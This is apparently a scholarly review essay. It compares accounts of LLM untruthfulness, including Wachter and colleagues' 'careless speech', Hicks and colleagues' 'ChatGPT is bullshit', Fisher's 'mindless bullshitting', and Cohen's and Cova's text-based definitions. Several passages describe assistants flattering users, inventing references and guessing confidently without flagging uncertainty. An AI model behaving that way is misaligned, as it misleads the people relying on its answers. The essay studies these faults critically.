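Wachter and colleagues keep Hyvönen's worry about the loss of shared facts but drop the motive. They write that providers presumably have no wish to undermine democratic debate, and that they design their systems to be persuasive and helpful. They present this as a single difference, but it is a large one. If careless speech is rough and confusing while bullshit is smooth and meant to convince, then an assistant's text belongs with the bullshit, because it is fluent and usually polite, and developers have tuned it to please.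 Hyvönen's idea that careless talk can damage something everybody uses still applies. The examples from the Trump administration don't carry over as evidence, because they concern brazen falsehoods told in public, while small untruths mostly reach one reader at a time, unnoticed.

### The case against "bullshit"

Wachter and colleagues call Frankfurt's concept of bullshit a helpful starting point but reject it as a name for what assistants produce. As they read him, a bullshitter wants only to be convincing and has no concern for truth. They accept that this would, in theory, describe a model that developers had not adjusted after the first stage of training. But developers have fine-tuned assistants, put them through RLHF and added guardrails, and some of this work favours truthful answers. For example, raters can mark down false answers, and developers can train a model on truthful answers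 that people wrote for difficult prompts. The resulting system is therefore not fully unconcerned with truth, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is not solely producing bullshit.

The word "solely" allows for a good deal of bullshit. The journal accepted the Oxford paper three weeks before Hicks, Humphries and Slater published *ChatGPT is bullshit* on 8 June 2024, so the Oxford argument is not a reply to them.

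One objection is that outside pressure is not the same as concern for truth. Suppose an advertising agency's lawyers strike out every claim that could get the client sued. The copywriter may still not care whether the remaining claims are true, and Frankfurt took some of his clearest cases from advertising. Wachter and colleagues could answer that they are judging the whole arrangement of people, companies and software, and that an agency with careful lawyers is not wholly indifferent to truth either. That answer is consistent, but it would mean that some of Frankfurt's best examples are not bullshit.

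Wachter and colleagues list sycophancy and assertiveness, as well as truth, among the qualities that training encourages. Liang and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of bullshit and treat AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Some of this training aims at truth, but experiments are needed to show whether all of it together leaves a model more or less responsive to the truth.

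Elsewhere in their paper, Wachter and colleagues describe language models as "incidental truth tellers" and write that companies design them to give answers that are convincing and feel helpful, whether or not they are true. This is hard to distinguish from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A better reason to prefer "careless" is that care comes in degrees. A company can want its product to be accurate, but not enough to delay a release. "Bullshit" would misdescribe that company because it suggests complete indifference to the truth.

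### Six answers and a seventh

All six sample answers count as careless speech, provided that they look trustworthy to an average user.

| Answer | Defect | How clear the case is |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong birthplace | Factual inaccuracy | Clear, and nearly identical to an example in the paper |
| B. "Reduces symptoms" | Inaccurate summary, or missing context | Arguable |
| C. One school's account of the First World War | Non-representative sources | Clear |
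| D. Strong returns, no mention of risk | Incompleteness | Clear |
| E. Article that does not exist | Invention, and a reference with no basis | Clear |
| F. Correct year, stated flatly after a guess | No sign of uncertainty | Depends on the model |

The definition works well for the fund and the bridge, which any term that requires a falsehood would exclude. The drug summary is harder to classify. If the treatment does reduce symptoms in general, the assistant has written something true that its source didn't establish, which one reader might call an inaccurate summary and another might call ordinary English.

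In the bridge example, whether the sentence is careless speech depends on more than its text. A model that had seen the opening date in dozens of documents could produce the same sentence without this defect. Asking the question ten times would help to tell the two models apart, since Wachter and colleagues treat answers that vary over time as a sign that the model should have expressed doubt. But a user who asks once and gets a year stated with confidence cannot tell whether the answer is careless speech.

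Taken literally, the definition covers answers that nobody would complain about. If a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant replies "Paris" with no link, the reply is careless speech, because the prompt is factual, an average user will believe the answer, and it has no reference to source material. The absence of doubt even counts twice, since it helps an answer meet the condition of form and is also a defect of content.

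Wachter and colleagues can hardly have meant this. Under uncertainty, they mention situations where sources are few or answers unstable, which suggests that a missing reference or hedge is a defect only where it would have been useful. That reading is more sensible, but it requires someone to judge each case. Incompleteness requires the same kind of judgment. Nearly every short answer is incomplete, so an omission counts only if the missing information is "vital". That depends on the reader, and an assistant often can't tell who is asking. A journalist compiling a table of past returns may need only the fund's figures, but a retired teacher deciding where to put her savings needs to hear about the risk.

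Hedged answers pose the opposite problem. If an assistant writes "I'm not certain, but I think she was born in Leeds" and the scholar was born in York, the sentence is wrong, but an average user might not take it as established fact. It could then fail the condition of form and fall outside the definition. A company could exploit this by adding mild doubt to every answer, which would make its assistant less useful and no more accurate.

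Wachter and colleagues concede some of this, writing that careless speech is "not an objective concept" and that observers can justifiably disagree about particular cases. This does little harm to the philosophical idea, but it makes careless speech harder to count. The broadcasters in the 2025 news audit worked from written criteria much like some of the seven defects, and their ratings still varied widely. A rate of careless speech would also depend heavily on how strictly one treated missing references. In that audit, 31% of answers had significant problems with sources, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including faulty quotes.

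Parts of the list are also out of date. The defects that concern references mostly describe a model working from memory, as GPT-4 commonly did in 2023. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) explains that when such a model writes a literature review, it generates the claims first and then predicts citations that might go with them, so the claims don't come from the works cited. An assistant that searches the web and links to what it found may at least find its sources before making its claims. The most relevant defect for such an assistant is the last on the list, inaccurate summaries, which still occur. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (2026) warns that a model may draw on other learned patterns and introduce errors even when the user supplies the source.

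### Whether the harm is new

Much of what Wachter and colleagues call a new type of harm, careless speech, had already been described before ChatGPT existed. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), mainly researchers at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six groups, one of which covers misinformation. They wrote that misinformation could reduce shared trust within a community. At scale, misinformed people and misinformation from language technologies might undermine "society's shared epistemology", meaning roughly the common ways people settle what is true.

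Weidinger and colleagues had also noticed that a model may give a one-sided answer, presenting a majority opinion as fact and so pushing minority views further to the margins. They connect this with common token bias, a model's tendency to favour whatever appears often in its training text. In one test, GPT-3 often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. Wachter and colleagues use the same bias to explain why answers lean towards a single school of thought. They first cite the 2021 report when discussing the guardrails that developers add against toxic content.

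Weidinger and colleagues also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. This anticipates the worry about small untruths, and simple arithmetic shows how much it assumes. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *r* the number of answers that people accept without checking. If errors are spread evenly, the number of false beliefs is about

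$$e \times r$$

With *e* at 0.01 instead of 0.5, the better model causes more false beliefs only if people accept more than 50 times as many of its answers. That is possible, since hardly anyone would consult a source that is wrong half the time, but it isn't obvious. Weidinger and colleagues qualify the claim with "arguably", and they are considering how serious the consequences are as well as how many errors people believe.

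Wachter and colleagues wrote that this category of risk is "not entirely new", although language models might increase its scale and severity. Jane Bambauer, a law professor, went further in a May 2023 article on negligent AI speech. Its first sentence, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *Journal of Free Speech Law*, is "Careless speech has always existed on a very large scale." She means the bad advice and wrong information that people constantly give one another, which the internet made visible. According to James, in *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of her article, she wants courts to start by treating AI output like search results or mass media in negligence law. Wachter and colleagues cite her article, but in connection with physical harm.

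The Oxford paper's main novelty is how it combines these concerns. Weidinger and colleagues discuss truth mainly as agreement with the facts. Wachter and colleagues treat answers that leave out context, uncertainty or sources as seriously as errors, and they make one party answerable for all of them. That contribution is useful even if the harm isn't new.

### Use of the term since 2024

The term has spread less widely than "bullshit" or "hallucination", and writers who adopt it don't always keep the definition. *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, a 2025 paper on the societal challenges of using language models for search, cites Wachter and colleagues when discussing who should be responsible for a model's output. It describes careless speech as harmful output produced without malicious intent. This description omits all seven defects and both parts of the condition of form. It also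 covers defamation and dangerous instructions, the acute harms that Wachter and colleagues had distinguished from careless speech.

Others use different words for the same problems. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, sorts the risks to truth under headings that include hallucination, misinformation, bullshit and relativism. The toxicology paper of 2026 uses "confabulation" instead. In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* (2025), Joe Slater, who wrote *ChatGPT is bullshit* with two other philosophers, uses a piece of *Star Trek* trivia to show that researchers who check facts with a chatbot may go wrong even when it invents nothing. Even the announcement of a talk by Wachter in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* promises examples of "hallucinations", presumably because the audience would know the word.

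No one seems to have published a sustained critique of the seven defects by late 2026, which may reflect limited attention more than agreement. The idea of gradual harm has been taken up more widely than the term "careless speech". Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can hide damage that builds up through everyday use. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. Their examples include repeated reassurance and selective exposure to information, neither of which requires any single answer to be defective. They present these as mechanisms to investigate and don't assume that repeated use is harmful.

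## The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

Wachter and colleagues rejected the word "bullshit" in 2024, partly because developers train assistants to be truthful. Other writers had been applying it to ChatGPT since its release. In December 2022 the business professor Ethan Mollick called ChatGPT "a consummate bullshitter" in *Harvard Business Review*. His example, which Fisher quotes, was that it would explain how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation. Mollick said he meant the word in a technical sense, but he defined it as convincing nonsense, whereas Frankfurt allowed that bullshit could be true. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, lists him among those who use the word as a synonym for nonsense. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, were closer to Frankfurt, arguing that a chatbot is not malfunctioning when it confidently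 produces false facts.

Most of these early pieces gave an opinion with little argument. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, supplied the argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit* in June 2024, and most later writers on the question respond to them.

### From word prediction to soft bullshit

Their case has roughly these steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
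2. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce text that passes for human writing, not to produce truths.
3. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, whether or not it has intentions.
4. Its output consists of meaningful sentences that look like somebody's statements.
5. So its output is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

Wyatt points out in *Output first* that "utterance" in the first step has to mean assertion. Someone who asks a question doesn't care whether the question is true, but only because questions are neither true nor false.

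The first step is broader than Frankfurt's account, which requires the bullshitter to misrepresent what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues noticed that some of Frankfurt's examples don't meet this requirement. Fania Pascal was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about injured dogs. When Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys, the advertisers can't have expected anyone to think they believed it. Hicks and colleagues therefore divide bullshit into hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit, which is not. They add that a person who talks for the sake of talking, with no hidden agenda, could still cause the harm Frankfurt feared, a loss of respect for the difference between true and false.

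The third step of the argument considers two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they presumably match its design, which is to produce convincing text. ChatGPT will still often be right, because people are right more often than chance, which makes true sentences often likely continuations. This is compatible with bullshitting, since human bullshitters also mix in plenty of truth to be more convincing.

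The first case isn't enough on its own, because it would also apply to a talking clock. The clock has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey the right time, yet nobody would call "It is ten past four" bullshit. Hicks and colleagues see a version of this problem, because a rock can't care about truth and it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements, and that its function is to make those statements seem true. A talking clock produces statements too, so the relevant difference is that people build clocks to be right. The argument therefore needs the second step, the claim about design, even if ChatGPT has no intentions.

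On this account, "bullshit" covers true outputs as well, whereas words such as "error" or "hallucination" apply only when something has gone wrong. ChatGPT produces the right capital of France in the same way as it produces an invented reference, so both count as bullshit. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts this and concludes that people should rely on a model only for things they can check. However, the word can't be used to compare models, because a model that rarely guesses and one that guesses most of the time would both produce nothing but soft bullshit.

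### The bullshit machine and the case for hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" and place it somewhere between a person and an ordinary tool such as a pen. They consider whether the bullshitter is really the person using it, such as a student who submits a generated essay. A student who cared about accuracy, they argue, would not use a program notorious for making up sources, so the student is bullshitting and ChatGPT is the tool. But ChatGPT supplies the content of the essay, whereas someone writing with a pen chooses every word. Unlike a person, however, ChatGPT can't start bullshitting on its own initiative.

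The student is a convenient example because he wants to bluff. Someone who asks when a bridge opened usually wants the date, so if the answer is bullshit, the reason must lie in the machine or the people who built it.

Hicks and colleagues also argue, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. They suggest two ways a program might have such an intention.

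The argument starts from the idea of function. Evolution kept hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is what hearts are for, and some philosophers explain the aims of minds in a similar way. Training resembles selection, since it keeps the settings that produce the desired text. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, it has something like an intention to pass for one. It would then be deceiving readers about what produces the text, not about the facts the text describes.

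The other way is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". We can predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win, without settling whether it literally wants anything. Hicks and colleagues argue that we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we suppose that it wants to tell the truth. On their account, it is better to suppose that it wants to seem like a normal conversational partner, and so to expect it to make something up when it lacks the facts.

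Dennett's test depends on how the particular model behaves, though. Someone who expected fluent invention would often be wrong about a model that almost always abstains when it can't answer. For a model that guesses more than half the time, "it wants marks on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers" may predict its behaviour better than either of the other descriptions. An assistant that identifies itself as an AI product also conceals little about what it is. Gorrieri notes that by October 2024 ChatGPT also carried a warning that it could make mistakes, although she thinks this was more to protect OpenAI from liability than to inform users.

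Hicks and colleagues admit that the hard version depends on controversial views about minds. It also conflicts with their aim of keeping the blame on people. A month after the paper appeared, Hicks (2024) restated the case for general readers in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Live Science reprinted the piece, and the reprint, *ChatGPT isn’t 'hallucinating'*, warns that attributing agency to programs may shift blame away from users and programmers. Calling ChatGPT a hard bullshitter attributes this kind of agency to it. The soft version, combined with the idea of a bullshit machine, makes it easier to hold people responsible.

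### Whether something without a mind can bullshit

Fisher thinks Hicks and colleagues were broadly right to compare language models with human bullshitters, but doubts that Frankfurt's idea applies so directly. Her first doubt is that indifference may itself be a state of mind. A person can be indifferent to football, but it is odd to say the same of a teapot. Hicks and colleagues take indifference to be the mere absence of concern, and Fisher accepts this definition for the sake of argument.

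Her second doubt is about the fourth step. On the usual philosophical view, a speaker says something only if she has the right kind of intention. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but neither has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it hasn't said anything either, so it has made no statement whose truth it could be indifferent to.

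Fisher's solution is to drop the mental vocabulary. In Fisher's definition, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a claim it has not assessed for truth. Fiction doesn't count, because the user wasn't looking for facts. Models bullshit by default, because ordinary next-word prediction doesn't include this assessment, but they could avoid bullshitting by assessing their claims first.

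The system could compare a draft with online sources before showing it, then remove or flag anything doubtful. It could also check earlier, by recognising a factual question and passing it to a program such as Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers from stored data, or by retrieving a passage from a document. Fisher doesn't require the check to succeed or the sources to be good. A person who repeats a false claim from a bad encyclopaedia is mistaken but not bullshitting. Even a model that checked its drafts and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting, and Fisher thinks it would be closer to lying.

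Hicks and colleagues are much less impressed by such additions. They hold that a model uses a database only to make its text more convincing, since it still writes both the query and the final answer by predicting words. Fisher's position seems better, because by the same reasoning a person who looked something up and misread it would be bullshitting. Many errors in the 2025 news audit came from outdated or misread sources. On Fisher's account, these would mostly be failures of fact-finding, provided the assistant drew its claims from those sources.

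As an illustration, Fisher asked ChatGPT in October 2023 to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 at which Major took a step too far, fell into the water, and came out soaked and smiling. In November she used the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no such documented incident and that she might be misremembering.

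It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it apparently had not, because other users could still get false stories from the same or similar prompts. Trying one prompt twice could not have shown much anyway. A denial such as "There is no record of this" may have become the more likely continuation without any check on whether it was true. A reader therefore can't tell from an answer whether it meets Fisher's definition.

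It is also unclear what counts as an assessment. Fisher has in mind a separate step, such as a search. Her definition doesn't settle whether a model that works from memory has assessed its claim if the internal activity that helps to predict its accuracy also affects its output.

### Training that rewards correct answers

The second step, that developers design these systems only to sound human, is the most important and has become the least convincing. Hicks and colleagues explain ChatGPT in terms of next-word prediction and attached tools, but they don't discuss the later stages of training, in which developers reward some answers over others.

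These stages don't automatically make a model more truthful. *The Polite Liar* attributes the indifference to truth to RLHF itself, arguing that raters reward helpfulness, fluency and tone. It defines bullshit as assertion governed by its effect on the audience instead of by the evidence. On this view, the reward causes the indifference, so a different reward could remove it. The paper goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward, because raters can mark down the errors they notice. But they can't notice every error, and a fluent answer may hide some.

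Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. A clumsily worded correct answer therefore scores higher than a well-written wrong one, so this training does not aim only at text that sounds human.

This reward still leaves one kind of indifference to truth in place. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, it gives nothing for "I don't know", so the model should always answer. The truth affects which answer the training favours, but not whether it favours answering. Consistent with this, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that leading models almost never abstained on questions from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties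 for errors.

Mohamadi and colleagues propose training models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalize errors, and this proposal applies that penalty during training. A larger λ strengthens the incentive to abstain.

Two other papers changed the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for answering "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TruthRL* (2025) got its best results when it neither rewarded nor penalised abstaining. Penalising it increased hallucination, and rewarding it made the models abstain too often. The papers disagree about the best setting, but both found that the reward strongly affects how much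 a model guesses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that indifference is built into any system that predicts words.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that rewards only change the probabilities of words and don't make a model care about anything. This is probably right, but it may not matter. A quiz contestant who cares only about the prize money still has to be right to win it, so the facts guide what she says, and her correct answers aren't bullshit. When she doesn't know the answer, she guesses, and the audience understands that the rules encourage guessing. A model trained with the 1-or-0 reward is in a similar position, except that its readers can't tell which answers are guesses.

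Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, makes a related point using the analogy of a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. A reader objected below the article that the magnetic and geographic poles are in different places, and that a compass becomes less reliable near them. The objection improves the analogy, because word frequencies are also a good guide in some cases, such as Shakespeare's titles, and a poor one in others, such as the birthplace of a little-known scholar, where the common answer can easily be wrong. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan, who prefer to define bullshit by the text itself, also argue that models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth.

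The argument from function can be used against Hicks and colleagues. Routledge draws on several philosophical theories of function, including Larry Wright's, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), the journal paper behind his article. Wright held, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. If developers keep certain settings in a model partly because those settings produce correct answers, producing correct answers is part of the settings' function, though imitating people may be another part.

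So the second step fails as a general claim about current models, but part of it still holds. Verifiable rewards require questions with answers that a program can check. No program can check whether an account of the First World War is balanced, or how much a saver needs to know about a fund, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement, and a persuasive answer may do as well as a good one. Correct answers can also be worded misleadingly. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers as facts, a trusting reader ends up with 15 false beliefs and no warning. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model's claims follow its own estimates of the truth, and Liang and colleagues designed their Bullshit Index to measure this.

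### Whether bullshit needs a motive

Routledge also disputes the first step. He argues that Frankfurt's project was moral, and that the bullshitter threatens respect for truth because he pursues some other aim at its expense. Without such an aim, the concept doesn't apply. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting, and Routledge thinks chatbots aren't either. He grants that they have biases, some from their owners' politics, but bias doesn't require indifference to truth.

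The actor is a weak counterexample, because nobody takes his lines as assertions, and the first step only makes sense for assertions. Pascal's remark is also a problem for Routledge. She was feeling sorry for herself in a nursing home, and it is hard to find an ulterior motive in that, so if Frankfurt's main example is a good one, bullshit doesn't require such a motive.

Gorrieri's definition of bullshit requires a motive, and she still concludes that ChatGPT produces it. She sets three conditions: the bullshitter has no regard for the truth of the statement, doesn't admit this, and has an ulterior motive. As evidence for the first, she asked ChatGPT about the biggest mushroom that ever existed. It described a 25-kilogram fly agaric in Australia, but she found no record of it. When she repeated the question, it described an 11-kilogram mushroom of another species. For the third condition,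 she argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users in the chat.

This account attributes the disregard for truth to the program and the motive to the company. That is unusual but not absurd, since an advertising agency may write lines for a client who profits from them. It is less clear that the company's motive is ulterior. A company that wants to keep its users has some reason to flatter them, but also some reason to give them correct answers, because people who keep catching errors may leave. The motive is ulterior only to the extent that users stay for reasons other than accuracy, such as charm, or because they don't notice the errors.

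### Nobody to answer for the claim

Better training does much less to answer Flenady and Sparrow's (2025) argument in *Cut the bullshit*. They accept that AI outputs are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and that most may be true, but their main concern is responsibility. A person who makes a claim commits to defending it with reasons if asked. Human bullshitters neglect this commitment, but other people can still hold them to it, whereas nobody can hold a language model to anything. If a model can't take on the commitment, it can't give testimony. Flenady and Sparrow call the result a "testimony gap", in which people treat the output as a report about the world but it is unclear who should answer for it.

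Flenady and Sparrow connect this with a complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing reaches all kinds of readers without its author there to defend it. Universities have largely dealt with the problem by naming authors and training readers. Some educators propose that students take responsibility for what AI tutors produce. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse, because it makes students vouch for claims they can't yet assess.

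*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* replies that they confuse human intent with a statistical system driven by accuracy, and that people have always learned from tools that aren't agents. The first point counts against their use of Frankfurt but doesn't address the testimony gap. A model that was right 999 times in 1,000 still couldn't be held accountable for the one wrong answer. The second point is stronger. A printed timetable can't be held accountable either, but people rely on it because somebody is responsible for what it says. The gap might therefore close if companies had to answer for their models' claims. The problem would then be a lack of accountability, and calling the output "bullshit" would add little.

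Landes is more optimistic about users. He imagines bluffing about a Monet painting of haystacks by remarking that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion looks closely, finds that the remark is right, and has still learned something after Landes confesses. The companion could learn nothing from a bluff about how long a friend slept last night, because there is nothing to inspect. Landes concludes that people can use AI's bullshit responsibly for anything within their "epistemic reach", meaning what they could find out for themselves with enough effort. This works for a programmer who can run the code, but less well for a first-year student with a list of claims about Kant, which is the case that worries Flenady and Sparrow.

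### The word in the classroom

Hicks hoped the label might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. Routledge thinks the label does harm because it encourages universities to ban AI and rely on detection tools, or to retreat to supervised exams, when they should be teaching students how AI works and how to question it.

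He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before, and a University of Reading study in which 94% of AI-written submissions went undetected. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would work, but they don't show that the word "bullshit" makes teaching worse. A student who has heard ChatGPT described that way might check its output more carefully. In his journal paper, Routledge offers further evidence that the rhetoric is counterproductive and argues that it conflicts with the consensus on good teaching.

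Routledge would prefer memorable words for particular faults, and suggests "botsplaining" for explanations that seem confident but have no basis, and "botlicking" for sycophantic answers that threaten critical thinking. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, is less partisan and asks when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea and when it might not be. He thinks one first has to understand how the models work and be able to recognise bullshit.

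As of late 2026, Hicks, Humphries and Slater don't seem to have published a reply to any of these critics. They restated their argument for general readers before the main objections were published.

### The six answers

By Hicks and colleagues' definition, all six sample answers are soft bullshit, and so are the correct sentences in the scholar's biography and the nine real articles on the reading list. The account works best for the answer about the bridge, because it applies even though the guess is correct. It works worst for the answer about the fund, which misleads by leaving out the risk. An answer that included the risk would also be bullshit, so we need another term to explain why it would be better.

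Fisher's verdicts depend on how the assistant produced each answer. The wrong birthplace is mindless bullshitting if it came straight from next-word prediction, but not if the assistant took it from a web page with the same error. The same goes for the one-sided account of the First World War, which might faithfully report a single book. If the assistant looked up the fund's returns, that answer isn't bullshit either, although it could still cost somebody her savings. The drug summary is harder to judge, because the assistant had the paper but may never have checked its own change from "reduced" to "reduces".

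Routledge's two terms, botsplaining and botlicking, cover little of this. The account of the war is an explanation, but it is based on one school's work, so it isn't quite botsplaining. It would be botlicking only if the user had already shown a preference for that school. Neither term fits the birthplace, the drug, the fund, the missing article or the bridge. Routledge could coin more terms, but "mistake" may be enough for the birthplace.

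## Defining bullshit by the text instead of the speaker

Hicks and colleagues count a model's true sentences as bullshit because their definition depends on how the text came about. In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen started from the text instead. He noticed that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the noun two meanings, "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Frankfurt's essay concerns insincere talk, which depends on the speaker's state of mind. People can talk nonsense sincerely, so whether a text is nonsense doesn't depend on what the speaker was thinking.

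### Honest people who produce bullshit

Cohen was mainly interested in academic writing. He quotes a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as a model case of bullshit, but adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. A student who believed the sentence and repeated it would be honest too. Conversely, someone who doesn't care about the truth can say something true by luck, which is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense but not in Cohen's. Cohen thinks he and Frankfurt are describing different things that share a name, and he doesn't take these cases to refute Frankfurt.

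Cohen is most interested in the fault he calls "unclarifiable unclarity". An obscure text has this fault if every attempt to clarify it produces something that no longer resembles what the author wrote. By a test Cohen borrows from Arthur Brown, a reader hasn't grasped a sentence if it seems just as plausible after adding or removing "not". Cohen also counts other faults as bullshit, including arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could ever check, such as the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex now than they did a hundred years ago.

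According to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had declined to define "clear" and hadn't settled how unclear a text must be to count as bullshit. A text may also seem obscure because it is original. These objections are fair but matter little for assistants, whose prose is usually clear. All six sample answers pass Brown's test, since any reader would react differently to "the fund has not shown strong returns".

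Cohen's reason for looking at the text is more useful here than his criterion. He wanted critics to judge "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not", partly to avoid accusing honest people of bad faith. Similarly, someone reading an assistant's answer can't see whether the assistant checked a claim, which is what Fisher's definition depends on, but can often look the claim up.

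### The case for judging a model's text

In 2025, Gunkel and Coghlan applied Cohen's shift to language models in a response to Hicks and colleagues. In his July 2026 talk, Wyatt attributes three reasons to them.

Models that developers have trained for accuracy appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Yet they still sometimes produce what most people would call bullshit. Hicks and colleagues can't easily explain this, because on their account indifference to the truth is what makes text bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan can point to faults in the text, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or shallowness.

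They also object to the comparison with human speakers. A person who doesn't care whether a remark is true could have cared, but it is highly contentious whether a language model could. A reader can tell that a reference is invented without settling that question.

Their remaining reason is that a definition should separate some of a model's answers from others. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in the philosophy of truth, and none of the five exists. In the other, he gives Claude a draft paper and asks for a report in the style of a tough referee at the journal *Mind*. The report identifies significant flaws he had missed, and he improves the paper. Hicks and colleagues have to call both the reading list and the report bullshit, which would be natural for the list but odd for the report.

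Wyatt concedes that these reasons aren't decisive, because a more sophisticated process-based account might answer some of them. Fisher's account arguably does. It explains how a model trained for accuracy can still bullshit (by answering without checking), it doesn't require the model to have attitudes, and it doesn't cover claims that the model has assessed. But it lacks the advantage of Cohen's account, which relies on something visible.

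Some faults don't appear in the text. When an assistant apologises for an error, the wording may be exactly what a sincere person would write. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that the fault in such a case lies with whatever produced the sentences, not with the sentences themselves. The guessed year for the bridge is a similar case. The sentence is true and clear, so a definition based only on the text would not count it as bullshit.

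### Sardines in oil

*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) gives the most developed definition of this type, though it barely mentions language models. In one of its opening examples, a diner in a cartoon orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Cova thinks the menu is bullshit even though its writer was not indifferent to the truth, since the name corresponds to the dish and an experienced customer could guess what was coming. Cova thinks the same of a CV that describes two months of typing survey results into Excel as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity".

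What these cases share is that they deflate. On Cova's definition, a claim is bullshit if:

1. it is presented as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or seems to be one at first sight; and
2. a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it a much less interesting contribution.

An interesting contribution gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to the people asking it. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot an obviously bad argument and knows what most people in the same community know. She doesn't have to be a specialist, but she needs some grasp of the subject to judge a technical claim. Cova admits that he couldn't tell a fake sentence about thermal equilibrium from a genuine one about entropy. Looking closely means asking what the claim means, then using easily accessible information to check that it is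 true, or at least reasonable, and not trivial. A claim can fail by being meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence or beside the point.

Because the definition includes the word "interesting", most lies aren't bullshit. A cheating husband who has to explain where he was at noon will do better with "lunch with Bob from the Accounting Department" than with "lunch with Barack Obama". Only the Obama story would be interesting enough to count as bullshit.

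Cova also explains how bullshit might harm its audience, which *On Bullshit* does not. Cova argues that bullshit is pleasant to believe only until someone looks into it, so people have a reason not to look and to resent those who do. In support, Cova cites studies in which people who found randomly generated sentences more profound also reported feeling more moved by them. The studies don't test whether this feeling makes people dislike checking. The explanation also fits small untruths badly, because nobody gets much pleasure from a wrong birthplace. A reader who doesn't check one is more likely to be busy or trusting than to enjoy believing it.

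Like the lunch with Bob, the birthplace is too dull to be bullshit on this definition. The fund is the example most like the menu, because "strong returns" sounds attractive until the reader takes a quick look at the risk. The non-existent article also qualifies, since it looks useful until someone searches for it. The drug summary and the account of the First World War are harder to judge. "Reduces symptoms" sounds better than what the paper found, but perhaps only a little, and one school's explanation of the war may still be illuminating after the reader learns that other historians reject it.

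The minimal competence requirement creates a larger gap. Cova includes it to protect people who propose bold hypotheses that take a colleague years to disprove. But it also exempts any error that an easy check would miss, so the harder an assistant's mistake is to detect, the less likely it is to count as bullshit in Cova's sense. Wachter and colleagues were most concerned about inaccuracies so subtle that only an expert would notice them.

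### Wyatt's simpler test

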